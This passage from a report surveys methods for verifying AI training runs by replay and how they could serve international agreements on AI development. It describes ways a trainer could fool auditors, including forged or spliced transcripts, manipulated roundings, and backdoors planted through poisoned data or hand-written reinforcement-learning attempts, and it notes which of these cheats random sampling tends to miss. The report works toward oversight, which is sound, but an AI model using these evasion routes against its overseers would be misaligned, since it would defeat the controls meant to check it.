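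The larger worry is that the checking program runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to protect the secret keys inside, and they assume the trainer can't copy or change its behaviour without invalidating the certificate. If that assumption fails, the trainer could forge the record.

In OVIG, an outside committee checks the training run. The trainer saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, and five committee members replay a random 5% of the stretches between checkpoints. Su and colleagues calculate that this adds 14.3% to the total computing in a modelled run that adjusts 25 million weights of the language model Qwen3-4B over a million steps. Five members each replaying 5% of the run would seem to add about 25%, so the figure may understate the committee's work.

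A trainer who cheats in only one stretch has a 95% chance of escaping the audit. Su and colleagues therefore require a deposit, about $493 in their example, which the trainer loses if caught. This may deter someone who cheats to save money, but a trainer determined to plant a backdoor might accept the risk.

Honest trainers can also fail an audit. Su and colleagues set limits on the allowed difference by comparing honest runs on ten types of GPU. Before they tripled these limits for safety, at most 0.433% of further honest checks exceeded them. When they reused the tripled limits with a different dataset, up to 1.1% of honest checks failed. An audit samples 25 stretches of training, and a single failure rejects the run. If each stretch had an independent 1.1% chance of failing, an honest trainer would fail the audit about 24% of the time. The limits should therefore be set using the same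 kind of data as the run.

Su and colleagues calculate that, in this example, the 2024 rounding log would add 4.75 times as much computing as OVIG and need 1,149 times as much storage. The example favours OVIG because OVIG saves only the 25 million weights being trained, while the log has to cover the whole model. Saving all 4 billion weights with their optimizer averages would increase OVIG's storage from about 50 GB to about 24 TB.

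### The methods side by side

| Method | Burden on the trainer | Burden on the auditor | Largest run shown | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log: Srivastava and colleagues | 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline time, probably on top of the cost of FP64; 20 to 96 MB of log per step | Repeats the whole run at 1.3 to 1.7 times the baseline time | GPT-2, 117 million weights, 1.1 million tokens; ResNet-50, 23 million weights, 78,125 steps | Exact match, but the trainer could manipulate the roundings |
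| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs: Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Estimated 2 to 10% more training cost, plus the cost of the proofs | Chooses samples and checks short proofs | No complete run; repeatability tested on a model with 7 billion parameters | Would catch widespread errors but could miss small ones |
| Fixed order: Donaghy and colleagues | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than PyTorch, before hashing | About 15 minutes per typical step on one H100 | 1.61 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | Exact for every step that someone replays |
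| Emulation: Badash and colleagues | Almost none | 41 to 53 seconds on a processor for one large matrix multiplication | Individual matrix multiplications | Exact for the operations it covers |
| Self-checking program: Liu and Sharma | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | Reads a certificate | 2.02 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | Likely to catch repeated cheating if the trainer can't tamper with the program |
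| Gradient spot checks: Su and colleagues | Saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and pays a deposit | Five members replay 5% of the run | Fine-tuning of up to about 1 billion weights in a model with 4 billion | Catches large deviations in the stretches it samples |

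## What replay can and cannot verify in an agreement on AI training

Srivastava and colleagues wrote for customers of commercial training services. Other researchers connected replay with agreements between states, in one case a year before the Stanford paper appeared. If two governments agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check how the other was using its chips, and could do so partly by repeating parts of the other's declared training runs. Researchers writing about such agreements call the trainer the prover and the auditor the verifier. The prover might be a government working with its own companies, and the verifier a rival government or an international inspectorate.

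### Shavit's chain of checks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system in which firmware, the low-level software built into each chip, interrupts the chip at random moments, copies the weights in its memory and records a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random because a trainer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. The trainer keeps the copies, and the hashes go either to storage that only the firmware can write to or to a server the auditor trusts.

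The trainer must then provide a *training transcript* for every snapshot, which contains the data, settings, random seed and checkpoints of the run that produced it. Once the auditor is satisfied that the transcript is genuine, they can use it to check whether the run broke a rule, such as a cap on total computing or a ban on certain data.

All this works only if the auditor knows which chips exist. Shavit therefore wants governments to keep a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, starting at the few factories that can make them. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, read their logs and look for signs of tampering. Shavit estimates that it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations, anywhere among 10 million chips, within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year,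 this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The auditor uses replay to test whether a transcript is genuine. Shavit ruled out repeating whole runs because of the expense and hardware noise. The auditor would instead rerun selected segments and accept a small difference, as in proof-of-learning.

Exact replay would remove that margin, which a cheating state could exploit more thoroughly than a cheating company could. Shavit assumes that a state might use more computing to forge a transcript than it used for the original run. Exact replay would also let the auditor hash the replayed weights and compare the hashes directly with the chip's log.

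An exact match doesn't prove that the transcript records what happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. Such code could replay perfectly on any GPU. A trainer could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, to stay under a limit on run size.

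To counter the second trick, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, which the auditor can check. The trainer could also commit to the data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will log. Baker and colleagues would check that the code has the structure of ordinary training. They report only limited experiments on defences of this kind and don't know which combination would be enough.

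### How later designs use replay

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe using replay to help account for how chips are used. Each data center would keep a register of what its chips did. The auditor would rerun some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and the trainer would then have to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this shared infrastructure "a tall order". They expect that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology.

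Baker and colleagues divide the auditor's task into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as declared?
- Do the declared models, data and code comply with the rules?
- Did known data centers do any large-scale work that nobody declared?
- Does anyone have a large cluster that nobody declared?

Replay can check whether declared work happened. It also helps expose secret work in a known data center, because the auditor can subtract verified work from the total. It can't reveal a hidden cluster or show whether a rule was worth having.

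They discuss nondeterminism in detail only for *inference*, which means running a finished model. The simplest fix they found is to use whole-number arithmetic for inference. For training, they say that an auditor could either eliminate the variation or model it statistically. They also note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own chips. So a very large run can be repeatable on one kind of hardware, but this doesn't show that a rival could reproduce it on another.

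Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, proposes gathering evidence with devices outside the chips, because rival states can't easily trust each other's chips. These devices, called network taps, would copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, hash it and send the auditor only the signed hashes. The trainer would store the traffic itself. Later the auditor would pick some hashes at random, and the trainer would have to supply the matching data. A sealed auditing environment inside the trainer's data center would then use that data to recompute the results.

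Cankaya wants this recomputation to be exact, partly to prevent hidden messages and partly because the auditing environment would contain several different computers, which might otherwise get different answers when checking an honest result.

The draft doesn't require the auditor to own the same hardware as the trainer. The trainer records what Cankaya's emulation software needs, including the exact weights, any custom code and how the model was divided among chips, so that the auditor can work out the order of the arithmetic. The trainer also has to avoid operations whose order depends on which thread finishes first. This record would be far smaller than the 2024 rounding log, but Cankaya has demonstrated the approach only for inference.

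### Would determinism cost too much?

In the comments on the web version of Cankaya's draft, one reader objected that exact replay depends on the whole system. A single nondeterministic component in the maths libraries, the communication between chips or the data pipeline is enough to break it, as is a software update. Forcing an entire fleet of chips to be deterministic forever would slow harmless work as well as forbidden work, and owners would move their serious projects to unmonitored chips.

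Cankaya replied that inference already normally gives identical results under fixed conditions. For example, the inference code for DeepSeek's V4 model is fully deterministic, and developers themselves want determinism because it makes training more stable. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the one before and there is "no cheap sampled re-check".

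That last point is too strong, since an auditor with a stored checkpoint can begin in the middle of a run. The objection about overhead depends on whether an agreement demands repeatability on one type of GPU or reproducibility across different devices. Repeatability on one type of GPU slowed Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues by only a few per cent, while reproducibility across devices slowed Gensyn's run more than fivefold. Cankaya's approach would in principle let the auditor reproduce results across devices with roughly the smaller slowdown, but somebody still has to build the emulator for training.

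Cankaya suggested verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. Such audits can measure what a model does but not how much computing went into it, so checking compliance with a cap on training would require other evidence in the meantime.

### What a random sample catches

Suppose a fraction p of a run's segments are false and the auditor replays n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false segment is about

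1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, this comes to 95%. The figure is the same whether the run has ten thousand segments or ten million. Cankaya's draft also gives this figure, and adds that 3,000 checks would be needed for the same confidence if only 0.1% of segments were false.

However, a small sample of checks is unlikely to find a single false segment. The ResNet-50 run described earlier has 15,625 segments of five steps each. If one is false, 300 checks have a 300/15,625 chance, or about 2%, of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the run.

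Cankaya argues that sampling can deter a state that wants to look compliant, because the state won't cheat if the chance of detection times the harm from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 2%, the harm would have to be about 50 times the gain. A 2% chance might still deter a government from a minor violation, but it is weak protection against a valuable backdoor that needs only a few altered steps.

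Sampling works much better for rules about large amounts of computing. If a trainer invents 10% of its declared work to cover for a secret run, 44 random checks will expose it with 99% probability. But a trainer could complete a forbidden run and splice its final weights onto the record of a permitted one, so that only the segment containing the join is false. Baker and colleagues say that random sampling would probably miss this, and propose checking every segment with a test that takes little computing, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. Accounting for chip-hours would also help, because the trainer would have to invent a lot of other work to explain the hours the forbidden run used.

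Sampling also requires stored checkpoints. The Stanford trainer only needs to keep hashes because its auditor starts from the beginning, but an auditor replaying segment 9,000 needs the weights and optimizer state from the end of segment 8,999. At roughly 10 bytes per weight, as in Open-1B's checkpoints, a model with a trillion weights would need 10 TB per checkpoint, or about 156 petabytes for 15,625 of them. Saving only 800 would reduce this to 8 petabytes, but each segment would then be much longer, and 300 checks would repeat 37.5% of the run.

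### Undeclared runs and hidden clusters

An auditor who replays every declared run could still miss an undeclared one. For data centers the auditor knows about, Baker and colleagues propose estimating the total computation from chip-hours or electricity use and comparing it with the verified work. The estimate is difficult because a chip's useful output can vary from below 1% to around 90% of its theoretical maximum. A trainer could also claim to have run the same job more often than it did, which would free chips for something else.

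Cankaya's draft adds a memory check. The auditor fills a machine's memory with random data to leave no room for a secret model, then tests whether the machine still holds that data. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has tried this in experiments that the draft describes as early-stage.

Clusters in unknown locations are a harder problem, and some designs do not address it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a report on network monitoring from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope. Cankaya also excludes them in the comments on his own draft, where he calls the solutions more political than technical.

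Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because a large run could be split across many small sites. Export controls already involve some of this tracking. But in 2023 Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold, many without the security features his plan needs, and governments may be unable to find them all. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that combining several detection methods would make such an operation very unlikely to stay secret. Whistleblower programmes could also help. Baker and colleagues consider them close to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

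### Secrets between rivals

The 2024 method gives the auditor access to the training data and the weights. A start-up might agree to that, but a government would be very unlikely to give a rival its most valuable model.

Shavit's remedy is a *trusted cluster*, a set of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The trainer gives the auditor hashes of the transcript and later loads the transcript into the cluster. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes, replays the chosen segments and reports only whether they passed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), another Oxford report, includes a similar facility in a scheme that it describes as possible within a few years, given serious effort.

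Cankaya doubts that rivals will ever trust the same complex chip. His auditing environment has at least three small clusters, one trusted by the trainer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. All receive the same inputs, and a result leaves the sealed area only after their outputs are compared. A precedent from nuclear arms control is CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from warheads and shows inspectors only a go/no-go answer.

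Reproducibility across different hardware is essential here. The clusters have to come from separate suppliers so that one flaw can't compromise them all, but they must produce identical outputs. There is little room for even slight differences, because these could leak a few bits of information that matter to the trainer.

Testing has not gone far. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the firm is building with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The pilot checks inference with DiFR, a statistical method that tolerates small numerical differences, so it won't show whether exact replay of training works between parties that distrust each other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features built into existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect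 that a capable state could hack current versions of these features. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for a shared facility, but they can't yet handle training at this scale.

### Thousands of chips and low precision

The 2024 tests used small models in FP32, but developers train large ones in 16-bit or 8-bit formats across thousands of chips. Gensyn's 48-GPU run is a step towards replaying training on that scale. Nobody in the work described here has replayed a run of thousands of chips on a different type of hardware.

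The replay would also be a large job. If a run on 10,000 chips for 90 days were divided into 15,625 segments, each segment would take about 58 chip-days. Replaying 300 of them would take 17,280 chip-days, or 1.9% of the run. A trusted cluster of 1,000 equally fast chips could finish in about 17 days. An emulator as slow as Badash and colleagues' simulator could not finish even one segment in any useful time.

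Baker and colleagues estimate that storing everything that passes through a single network tap between chips or servers would fill a terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Taps would therefore have to sample the traffic or process it as it passes.

Very large runs may also include hardware errors. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. At that rate, the imaginary run would have about 0.65 errors, and a single one would make an honest trainer's weights differ from a full replay from that point on. Replaying the run in segments limits the damage, because the next segment starts from the weights the trainer actually had. But as Cankaya points out, a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was a cosmic ray or cheating. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, and Cankaya's draft doesn't specify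 how.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores its attempts receive. Much of the training data is therefore created during the run, so the trainer can't commit to it in advance. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend his precommitment to this case. One of the main defences against forged transcripts, putting the data in a random order that the auditor can check, doesn't work here either.

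If the auditor accepts the recorded attempts as data, an exact replay will confirm the weight updates but not where the attempts came from. A trainer could write them by hand to plant a behaviour. To rule this out, the auditor would also have to regenerate a sample of attempts from the checkpoint that supposedly produced them, using the same random seeds, and recompute their scores. Where the model used a website or another program, the record would have to include the responses it received, because they may differ next time.

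Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the trainer did not generate the data in a way that helps an attack, but they don't test this. Cankaya's exact replay of inference could be part of the solution. None of these projects has tried combining it with an exact replay of the training updates, although a cap on training that left out reinforcement learning would have a large gap.

### A verified run is not a safe model

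A trainer can describe a run honestly and still produce a dangerous model. The transcript might show that the run stayed under a computing limit, but Baker and colleagues warn that such a limit may not correspond to the harm governments want to prevent. The problem gets worse as algorithms become more efficient, because each year a run of the same size can produce a more capable model.

Replay also cannot detect poisoned documents that the trainer includes in the declared data. If a few thousand documents teach the model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase, the replayed run will reproduce the same backdoor, bit for bit. The auditor would have to recognise those documents or find the behaviour by testing the model. Cankaya lists backdoor detection among the draft's open research questions.

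A verified transcript makes testing more useful. It ties the model under test to a particular run, so the trainer can't substitute a safer model, and it shows evaluators what the model was trained on. The trusted cluster could run these tests without revealing the weights. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the science of such evaluations was still in its early stages, and that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even if engineers solved the security and authenticity problems.
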